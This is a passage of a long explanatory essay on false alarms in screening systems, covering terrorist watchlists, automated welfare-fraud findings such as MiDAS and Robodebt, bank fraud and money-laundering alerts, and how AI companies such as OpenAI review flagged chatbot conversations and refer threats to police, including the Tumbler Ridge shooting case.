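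Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults in 2023 to find out how many false alarms the public would accept. Each respondent read about 200 passengers, among whom the software had flagged between 1 and 30 innocent people and up to four real suspects. Respondents then chose between catching more criminals, with more false alarms, and protecting innocent people's privacy, with fewer alerts. From the answers, the researchers estimated that Finns would tolerate false alarms for 12.9% of air passengers, or about 26 in 200, and 11.1% of ferry passengers.

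A rate of 12.9% would mean about 65 million false alarms a year across the EU's 500 million passengers, and it is hard to believe that respondents had so many in mind. The estimate is close to the largest number that anyone in the survey saw, so a different range might have produced a different answer. The number of real suspects caught made no detectable difference to people's tolerance of false alarms, which was about the same whether they read that the software had caught four suspects or none.

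This suggests that respondents were not weighing one kind of error against the other. They may have been expressing a general trust in the police, which is high in Finland. Only 2.1% said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination there, so most had little reason to expect to be stopped. The survey shows that the public would probably not object to the system, but officials can't use it to decide where to set the threshold.

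### The case for the lists and for secrecy

Before September 2001, the American aviation authority had 12 people on its No Fly List and did not know that the State Department kept a much longer list of suspected terrorists. A shared list lets an airline clerk, a visa officer and a traffic policeman all use what one agency has learned. In May 2010, a shared list helped stop Faisal Shahzad from leaving the country. Investigators identified him and put him on the No Fly List two days after a car bomb failed to explode in New York's Times Square. The airline missed the update and let him board a flight to Dubai, but border officers saw his name on the passenger list and stopped the plane before it took off.

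Defenders also say critics misunderstand what a listing means. Russ Travers, who helped create the list, told CBS News that being listed does not make someone a terrorist, only a person who "needs a closer look". If a closer look were all that followed, low precision would be acceptable, as it was for the first phone calls about a BioWatch flag. The argument is strong for a second search of a suitcase but weak for a flight ban or a traffic stop in which the officer has been warned to approach with caution.

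The government keeps listings secret because a suspect who learned of one could change plans, destroy evidence or work out who had informed on them. A terrorist group that could check its members' names could also choose unlisted members for an attack. Secrecy does less to prevent this when a listing has visible effects, because a group can send a member on a harmless trip and see whether staff let that person board. It is much more effective when a listing only affects a visa check that the applicant never sees.

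Keeping the evidence secret is easier to defend than keeping the listing secret, because the evidence may expose an informant. Britain partly solves this problem in some security cases by having a lawyer with a security clearance see the secret evidence and argue for the person concerned, though the lawyer usually cannot discuss it with them afterwards. In Ibrahim's case, such a lawyer might have noticed the wrongly ticked boxes within weeks.

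Beth Williams, the only Republican on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, dissented from its January 2025 report on the watchlist, while Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* argued that the system needed much larger changes. Neither side can cite a count of the attacks the list has prevented. Most successes would be invisible, since a suspect who cannot get a visa may never come.

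### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the government renamed the Terrorist Screening Center the Threat Screening Center. Its work had already spread beyond terrorism. Since 2015 it had been authorised to list members of international criminal organisations, and by 2023 that separate list had about 40,000 people.

President Donald Trump widened the search for threats with two memoranda, one in each of his terms. Both are called NSPM-7 because the numbering restarted in his second term. The first, signed in October 2017, directed agencies to share information about other kinds of threat, such as hackers, foreign spies and organised criminals. The second, signed in September 2025, concerns domestic terrorism and political violence. It directs FBI-led task forces to investigate the people and organisations behind such violence, and lists anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity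 among the ideas that commonly motivate it.

The later memorandum could lead to more listings even if the standard stays the same. At the time of the 2009 audit, FBI policy required agents to nominate everyone under full investigation for domestic terrorism. If that policy still applies, more investigations will add more names. The list has fewer than 6,000 US persons, so even a few thousand more would increase that number a great deal. Political opinions are also weak evidence of violence. Millions of people dislike capitalism and almost none of them will attack anyone, so the likelihood ratio of such a view is probably not far above 1.

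DHS narrowed its screening in June 2025 by ending Quiet Skies, a programme separate from the watchlist that picked out passengers for extra screening and sometimes had air marshals watch them during the flight. DHS said that the programme had cost about $200 million a year and had never stopped an attack. It may still have been useful as a deterrent, but foiling no attacks is a poor result for a system that watched so many travellers.

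In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies on preventing and correcting watchlist errors about US persons. Police who stop a possible match are supposed to call the Threat Screening Center, which confirms or rules out the match and can update the record. In GAO's next report, *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), 12 of the 26 law enforcement entities interviewed said their officers did not call consistently. A missed call could leave a suspect's record out of date, or leave an innocent driver confused with someone on the list.

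The list has lost much of its outside supervision. Within days of the oversight board's January 2025 report, Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving Williams as its only member. In April 2026 she issued a report supporting Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A critic quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said the board no longer had the multiple members or the independence it was meant to have. The board had helped expose misuse of Section 702 because its members could read classified files. People trying to get off the watchlist cannot read such files, so they depend on someone with access to check them.

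## What happened when fraud detection systems acted on their own flags?

Banks have screened card payments automatically for decades. A cardholder can often clear up a mistake by answering a text message, which nobody on a watchlist can do. Governments have used similar methods to look for people who claim benefits they are not entitled to. Several stopped people's benefits or demanded money before anyone had properly checked the flag.

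### Card payments

A bank's software scores each card payment before approving it. If the score is high, the bank can decline the payment and ask the customer whether it was genuine. A customer who says yes can usually pay on the second try. If the software misses a fraud, the customer will probably notice the charge within weeks and dispute it. The bank therefore learns about many of its false alarms and most of its missed frauds.

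Banks in Britain stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025 and failed to stop £595 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. They therefore stopped about 69% by value, although some of the payments they blocked may have been genuine. The losses came from 3.78 million cases, averaging £158 each, and banks refund almost all of these losses.

False alarms are common. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) surveyed more than 1,200 online merchants, who rejected 5.2% of orders on average because they suspected fraud. About 65% of merchants put their false positive rate between 2% and 10%, and another 13% put it above 10%. These are rough estimates, since merchants seldom find out whether a customer they turned away was honest.

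Most customers who have had a card payment declined for suspected fraud seem to accept the practice. American Banker's *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found* cites a survey in which 20% of consumers had had a payment declined for this reason in the previous year. Of those, 70% thought such declines were necessary.

The usual formula shows why so many false alarms can be tolerable. If a message from the bank takes up 50p worth of the customer's time and trouble, and would prevent an average loss of £158, the bank should send it whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.3%. If declining the payment outright does £10 of harm, the bank should decline it only when the chance is above about 6%. The bank has reason to avoid both missed frauds and false alarms, because it refunds most frauds and may lose customers whom it turns away too often.

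Asking the customer does not always stop fraud. Criminals trick people into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks use to confirm payments. In other frauds, they persuade the customer to send the money. UK Finance notes that victims of investment scams are likely to ignore warnings if they trust the person they are paying. Losses from all frauds in which customers sent the money themselves rose 19% in 2025, to £576 million.

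### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits while earning wages. The state was short of money, and its auditors had criticised the agency for missing overpayments.

MiDAS compared the earnings claimants reported each week with the earnings their employers reported each quarter. To compare them, the agency often spread the quarterly total evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives $462 for every week, so the person appears to have hidden seven weeks of earnings.

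The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. No employee had to approve the finding. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and reopened cases from as far back as 2007. The Associated Press (2017) reported that penalties were two or four times the supposed overpayment and that the state took money from wages and tax refunds. At the maximum benefit of $362 a week, the person in the example could have owed $2,534 in repayments and $10,136 in penalties.

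*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes or went bankrupt. Meanwhile, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the first 20,000 or so computer-only cases that the state reviewed, according to another Associated Press report (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the full review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

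| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The state reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, or 70%. It said that in most of these cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. If so, MiDAS was much better at detecting overpayments than fraud, but the penalties were for fraud.

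Carr and others say about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. That figure was originally an estimate of everyone the agency had accused, rightly or wrongly, and the final review covered nearly 50,000 people. The true number is uncertain because some people had more than one case.

By August 2017, the state was refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people.

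### Robodebt in Australia

Australia made the same mistake, averaging income over a longer period. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had yearly totals. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that the scheme, known as Robodebt, divided the yearly total by 26 and raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported. A student who earned nothing for half the year and A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those on benefits.

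Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payroll records. Robodebt left it to recipients to find payslips that could be several years old, and used their average income if they didn't. Without the staff work, the government could increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

About 526,000 people received debt notices. Some borrowed money or drew on their pensions to pay. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the official inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices.

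Robodebt's errors are hard to summarize in a single rate. In early 2017, the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received a letter owed nothing. But that figure counted a debt as correct if the person could not disprove it. The government later conceded that income averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, which made every debt that relied only on averaging invalid. Some of the people with invalid debts had probably been overpaid, but nobody knows how many.

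According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, lawyers warned the social services department in November 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that income averaging did not comply with the law. Tribunals later ruled against it repeatedly, but the government neither appealed nor changed the method. The rulings were unpublished, so each one helped only the person who had brought the case. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019.

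Repairing the damage has taken longer than the scheme lasted. In the first settlement, in November 2020, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then found evidence that led to a second claim, and a court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered for a share, SBS reports. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Australian Department of Social Services expected those payments to begin before the end of 2026, more than ten years after the first debts. The scheme was meant to save money, but AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts its cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

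### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a harsh repayment rule did at least as much harm as the software. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance, and parents had to pay part of the bill themselves. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share, or if a form was missing a signature, the authority often demanded back the whole year's allowance. A parent who received €10,000 and fell €500 short on their own share could therefore owe the full €10,000.

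Investigators treated some families as suspects because of the childcare agency they used. They stopped payments to whole groups of parents, reportedly because they assumed that 80% of such a group was cheating. From 2013, the authority also used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The authority never formally removed human checking, and officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. But Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials received no explanation for a score. An official who is told only that a family is high-risk has little to check, and may look harder for a missing document. The all-or-nothing rule then made any such mistake very expensive for the family.

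In 2017 the national ombudsman urged the authority to compensate more than 200 families from one agency. The highest administrative court supported the harsh reading of the law until October 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had asked for compensation, and the authority had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. That is around 60% of applicants but, as with the watchlist complaints, it is weak evidence about people who did not apply. The model had also never scored many of the applicants. Many families were still waiting for a final settlement more than ten years after the first payments stopped.

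### British families who seemed to have emigrated

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but some don't report the move. So HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for claimants whose travel records suggested they had left the country for at least 12 weeks.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why these records were misleading. They came mainly from details that airlines submit before departure, so a passenger who cancelled at the last minute could appear to have left. They also covered only flights, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The same was true of someone who flew out of Belfast, came back through Dublin and crossed the land border.

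The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes a family who had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. They received a letter from HMRC two years later.

HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where someone lived. In a 2024 trial, experienced staff first looked for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain, which removed about an eighth of the cases. Those staff were not available when the full scheme began in August 2025. HMRC considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The search also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the scheme had started.

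HMRC stopped each family's payments when it sent the first letter. Many claimants who had travelled within Europe received 14 pages with more than 70 questions. By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, or removed because of a job in Britain | 14,156 | 59% |
| Not eligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Not yet settled | 628 | 3% |

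HMRC eventually let people confirm by phone that they lived in Britain, so a few of the 14,156 may not have been eligible. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data-sharing bungle* (2026) reports an earlier, higher count of 17,048 claimants whose payments HMRC had resumed by the end of December, perhaps including some it later found ineligible.

These repairs were much faster than those in Michigan or Australia. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, and by the end of December it had completed 93% of the enquiries into eligible families. But it could not say how long the average family had gone without money, and it had paid a total of only £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

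Stopping payments immediately saved little. A month's benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two. HMRC estimated that about 9,500 of the claims would prove ineligible, so giving everyone a month to reply first would have cost roughly £1 million to £2 million. It expected the scheme's first phase to save £60 million, mostly by ending payments that could otherwise have continued for years. HMRC could have kept about 97% of that saving without suspending anyone who replied with good evidence.

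HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks first whether the claimant has a job, uses ferry and rail records as well as flight records, and suspends payments only if the claimant does not respond within a month. It began with 50 cases a week, compared with more than 5,000 in the busiest week of October.

### Money laundering alerts

Banks must also watch for money laundering, in which criminals pass money through accounts to hide where it came from. Software raises an alert about an unusual pattern, and an employee decides whether to report it to the authorities. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, 19 American banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed reports on about 640,000 of them, or 4%. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. These figures suggest that about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry.

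Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10% of such reports further. Both figures probably understate how useful the reports are, because investigators also search old ones when they already have a suspect. Still, the volume is large, with American institutions filing about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year.

A false alert that an employee dismisses does the customer almost no harm, but closing an account can leave someone unable to receive wages or pay rent. Figures from the British regulator show that banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, but not how many of those customers were innocent.

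Unlike a cardholder, a customer reported by their bank often gets no chance to explain. Laws against "tipping off" generally forbid the bank to tell customers about the report, since real criminals could move their money. Banks can still ask ordinary questions about a payment, but customers who don't know what the bank suspects will struggle to correct a mistake.

### Why banks report too much

Banks have strong reasons to report cases they think are probably harmless. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in US penalties after failing to stop money laundering, and no bank has paid anything comparable for reporting too many innocent customers.

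Suppose a report costs a bank $500 in staff time, the regulator discovers one in ten of the launderers the bank fails to report, and the fine for each one discovered is $10 million. The expected fine for not reporting a launderer is $1 million, so the bank will report anyone with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one. Doubling the fine would halve that threshold. The bank does not count the harm to the customer or the time police spend reading the report.

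The economist Előd Takáts analysed this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, investigators rely on banks to tell them which transactions deserve attention. As fines rise, banks report weaker suspicions, and the reports become less informative. If a bank reported every customer, it would never miss a launderer, but its reports wouldn't help investigators decide whom to investigate. Takáts concluded that lower fines, or a fee for each report, could help investigators catch more criminals.

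The growth in reports fits this theory but does not prove it, because the number of payments has also grown and banks may have become better at finding crime. American agencies recognised part of the problem in October 2025, when they told banks that they need not document a decision not to file a report. This makes not filing less work, but does not change the penalty for wrongly failing to file.

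### What made some systems ruinous

HMRC's flags caused a scandal, while card holds that are often wrong cause little anger. Precision does not explain this difference, because at least 38% of HMRC's flags were right, far more than the one in 10,000 in the billion-account example. The systems differed much more in what happened to flagged people who did not or could not answer.

| System | First step after a flag | What happened if the person did not answer | Time to put right |
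|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Decline the payment and ask | The payment stayed blocked | Minutes to days |
| MiDAS | Send a questionnaire | A fraud finding and a penalty | Up to ten years |
| Robodebt | Ask the person to explain a mismatch | A debt based on average income | Up to ten years or more |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Often stop payments and demand documents | A demand for the whole year's allowance | More than ten years for some |
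| British child benefit, 2025 | Stop payments and demand documents | The benefit ended | Mostly weeks or months |

When a cardholder doesn't answer a message about a payment, the only result is a failed purchase. The welfare agencies, however, treated silence as evidence of guilt, although many people had moved, never saw the letter or no longer had the documents. Someone who is cheating is only slightly more likely not to reply, so silence is weak evidence of fraud. It might justify a second letter or a phone call, but not a penalty of four times the debt.

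The agencies also inferred facts from records that did not establish them. A yearly income does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and an airline booking does not show where someone lives. The resulting errors consistently affected the same kinds of people, such as those with irregular work or those who lived near the Irish border.

Checking a flag by asking the person involved is harder for a benefits agency than for a bank. A bank usually asks the victim, who wants to help, while an agency has to ask the suspect, whose word is weaker evidence. The agency may therefore need documents, but it can look in its own files first, as HMRC did when it checked for a job.

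Checking cases before paying avoids the need to recover money later. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a system for American food benefits in which AI flags a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match a payslip, and an experienced employee checks it before the state pays. Reviewing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with these flags. The simulation assumed that 80% of the flags would be correct, which nobody has yet shown in practice. But the flags do give employees a specific discrepancy to check, unlike the unexplained scores in the Netherlands.

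### Would human review have prevented the harm?

The Robodebt inquiry concluded that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did" (IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). Michigan also acted to keep people involved, passing a law in January 2017 that banned fraud findings without human verification (Associated Press, 2017).

Michigan's own figures suggest that involving investigators in every case would have prevented only some of the wrong findings. The state reversed 85% of the findings made by computer alone and 44% of those in which an investigator was also involved. If investigators had also handled the computer-only cases, with the same 44% reversal rate, there would have been about 16,500 fewer wrong findings, but about 27,600 would have remained. This assumes that the two groups of cases were similar, which may not be true, since the system did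 not choose at random which cases to send to an investigator.

The investigators went wrong largely because they relied on the same averaged wages as the computer. Halfway through the review of their cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged wages.

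The British case is even clearer, because a member of HMRC staff, not an automated system, made each suspension, following guidance. The wider scheme had lost a check against different evidence by someone experienced enough to interpret it. Even that check would not have been enough. When HMRC brought back a simpler version, it cleared 5,327 people, or 38% of those who turned out to be eligible or in work. The rest needed a chance to explain before their money stopped.

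Reviewers can therefore prevent much of the harm if they have independent evidence, enough time and the authority to reject a flag. Experiments on human reviewers can test whether they would use that authority or mostly defer to the software. Requiring a person to decide can also cause long delays. During the pandemic, Michigan received a huge number of unemployment claims, many of them from criminals using stolen identities. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that by December 2022 the state's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Honest claimants in those unpaid cases had received no benefits, even though no computer had declared them guilty.

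## What do today's AI monitors do with a possible threat?

AI companies also use human reviewers to catch their software's mistakes. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how a ChatGPT conversation about violence can lead to a report to the police.

### From a conversation to a referral

Software checks conversations first, using classifiers, hash matching (which recognises copies of known files), and AI models that reason about what a user has written. When the software flags something, a trained reviewer reads the flagged passage and the surrounding conversation, and considers any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review.

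If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate further in a small number of cases that suggest serious harm. They assess the risk against set criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date.

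These steps resemble the ladder in the water works case, except that in OpenAI's description, no employee asks the user for an explanation before the ban, the way a bank asks a customer about a doubtful card payment. The user can explain only on appeal, after losing the account. The post also describes no way to contest a referral.

OpenAI added some milder steps in October 2026. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Applying this rule requires guessing users' ages, and adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can prove their age to an outside company.

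### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case and some urged managers to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her to the police, because it did not think the conversations showed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

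On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at her former school, injured about two dozen other people, and killed herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. CTV News' *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026) reports that the FBI told Canada's national police, the RCMP, about both accounts on 15 February.

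The shooting was a missed threat even though the monitor worked. The software flagged the shooter eight months before the attack, and reviewers took the flag seriously enough to ban her. But the attack did not depend on ChatGPT, so the ban could not prevent it.

The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the company's public relations side, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that public relations does not influence such decisions. No court has ruled on these claims.

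### What OpenAI could have known in June 2025

The police knew much more than OpenAI, which had only the conversations. Diab notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that officers had visited the home several times over her mental health, that she had been hospitalized against her will, and that police had once seized guns from the household. The last visit was in the spring of 2025, months before OpenAI's flag.

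Neither set of facts proved that she would attack anyone. Many people describe violence to a chatbot, and many families have had police visits over someone's mental health. But the two kinds of evidence are largely independent, so together they would have raised the estimated odds of an attack much more than either did alone. Only the police could have combined them, and they could have done it by looking her up in their own records, without visiting her first.

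A referral in June might still have changed nothing, because officers who visited then might have found a troubled teenager with no plan. American prosecutors allege that she discussed the attack in private messages with a man in Washington state from November 2025, and that in January she was considering her old school as the target instead of a shopping mall.

Global News (2026) reports that police had seized firearms from the home a couple of years earlier and returned them after a successful court petition. A relative said the guns were returned only about a month before the shooting. If so, a referral in June could have given the police a reason to oppose their return. It is unclear how much that would have mattered, because police initially said they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, but according to a court filing reported in November 2026, they had returned a gun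 used in the attack.

Diab concludes that AI companies are badly placed to predict violence because they lack this kind of context. That is a good reason for a company not to decide alone that a user is dangerous, and also a reason to tell someone who has the context.

OpenAI's use of the word "imminent" probably caused much of the damage. It may have taken the word from American law, which lets communications companies disclose users' messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. The rule protects privacy, and a distant threat is less likely to be carried out. But a threat months away gives the police more time to check it and more ways to prevent it without an armed response.

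A calculation with invented numbers shows how low the threshold for a mild referral could be. Suppose one in 1,000 of the users whom OpenAI bans after conversations like these would go on to commit a mass shooting, an officer spends two hours checking each user against police records, and these checks stop one in four of the real attackers. The police would spend about 8,000 hours, or between four and five years of one officer's work, on each attack they prevented. Most governments would consider that time well spent. The police would also have looked into nearly 4,000 harmless people, which is easier to defend for a search of records than for a visit by armed officers.

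### Changing the threshold

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

If "several months ago" means before the shooting, as seems likely, OpenAI might have caught the case by applying the new criteria to closed files. A company that lowers its reporting threshold usually applies the new one only to new flags, even though its old files include people it would now report. After the shooting, OpenAI agreed to review past cases. The number of additional referrals from that review would show how far the threshold had moved.

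The ban also stopped OpenAI from monitoring the account. Van Rootselaar could open another one under new details, and reviewers who saw the second account would have had no reason to connect it with the first. Leaving a dangerous user's account open to monitor it would be hard to justify, particularly if the chatbot was making things worse, as the families' lawsuits claim. But if a company bans someone over violence and makes no referral, nobody is in a position to notice if the danger grows.

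Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their child's get a message if OpenAI closes the child's account over violence. Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her, so the policy would have covered her if her mother had linked their accounts. A parent knows far more than a reviewer about what a teenager means. A message home also does less harm than a police visit in most families, though not in violent ones.

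### Canada's response

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and were disappointed that it offered no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the automated systems' thresholds. In March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the AI minister further assurances, and the minister said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model.

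The Logic quotes British Columbia's premier, David Eby, as saying that companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, especially when they face no apparent consequences for missing them. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also favours mandatory reporting.

Several Canadian law professors think such a duty would produce too many reports. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (The Canadian Press, *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). Geist (2026) warns that making chatbot companies liable for reporting what users write in private also creates risks. Diab expects that companies would report doubtful cases to protect themselves, leaving the police to sort them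 out, and that people would stop telling chatbots about difficult feelings.

Some commentators have proposed a body of trained assessors between the companies and the police, like the Canadian agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious payments. Diab objects that these assessors would be judging the same fragments of conversation as the companies, but that would be true only if they had no other information. If the law let them consult police and health records, they could combine the evidence, which nobody did in June 2025. Many people would object to giving them that much access.

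Lawsuits are already putting pressure on AI companies to report possible threats. Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits because it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Users whom OpenAI wrongly refers may never find out who reported them, so they will probably sue much less often. Banks faced similar incentives and filed more and more reports.

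### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the number rose after the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so OpenAI made roughly one referral for every 6 million of them that quarter.

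OpenAI referred 200 people, few enough that most users face almost no risk of a mistaken referral. But we can't tell from the total how many referrals were right. If 10 of the 200 people would have hurt someone, the precision was 5%, and if 100 would have, it was 50%. OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to news reports about two cases as support.

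One of them concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. Police held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

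The chatbot's missing replies could matter a great deal, because a violent sentence may read differently if the chatbot had just proposed a piece of fiction or had spent an hour encouraging the user's anger. Every agency that handled the case after OpenAI had to rely on what OpenAI chose to send.

The farmer's case also reveals little about the 200 referrals. If the police held him for the 54 days up to 13 August, they arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made that referral before the quarter began. The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking can be frightening and dangerous, but it is much less serious than the mass killings that people have in mind when they argue for looser criteria.

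An outsider would need several more figures to judge the system.

| Figure | What OpenAI has published | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flags for violence | Nothing | How many flags reviewers dismiss |
| Bans for violence, and bans reversed on appeal | Nothing | Roughly how often reviewers are wrong |
| Referrals | More than 200 in one quarter | How much work the police receive |
| What the police found in each case | Links to two news reports | The precision of referrals |
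| Known attackers who had used ChatGPT, and how many it had flagged | Nothing | A rough estimate of sensitivity |

OpenAI could get the number for the last row by looking for attackers' accounts once their names become public, as they usually do, rather than by searching a billion accounts for missed threats, which would be hopeless. That is how it found Van Rootselaar's second account. The number would be small and would leave out attackers whom the police had already stopped, but it would be far more useful than having no number.

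OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" but, as Rijo points out, has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation between January and June 2026, more than 300 for every violence referral in a similar period. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it. Software can match an image to a known illegal one almost with certainty, but it has no comparable way to identify a violent intention.

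Even reports about images can be mistaken when the image is new. In 2021, Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes how many accounts it bans and how many it restores on appeal. Its best-known referral came after it noticed, in September 2025, that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state was using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Over ten days it banned the accounts, warned the organisations and informed the authorities. A person planning a shooting leaves most of the evidence where an AI company can't see it, but Claude was carrying out parts of this attack and leaving a record of each step, so Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in June 2025. The targets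 could also search their own computers for traces.

### Blocking questions about biology and hacking

Companies also monitor requests that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer. These monitors usually block the reply without alerting the police, so companies can tolerate a much higher rate of false positives.

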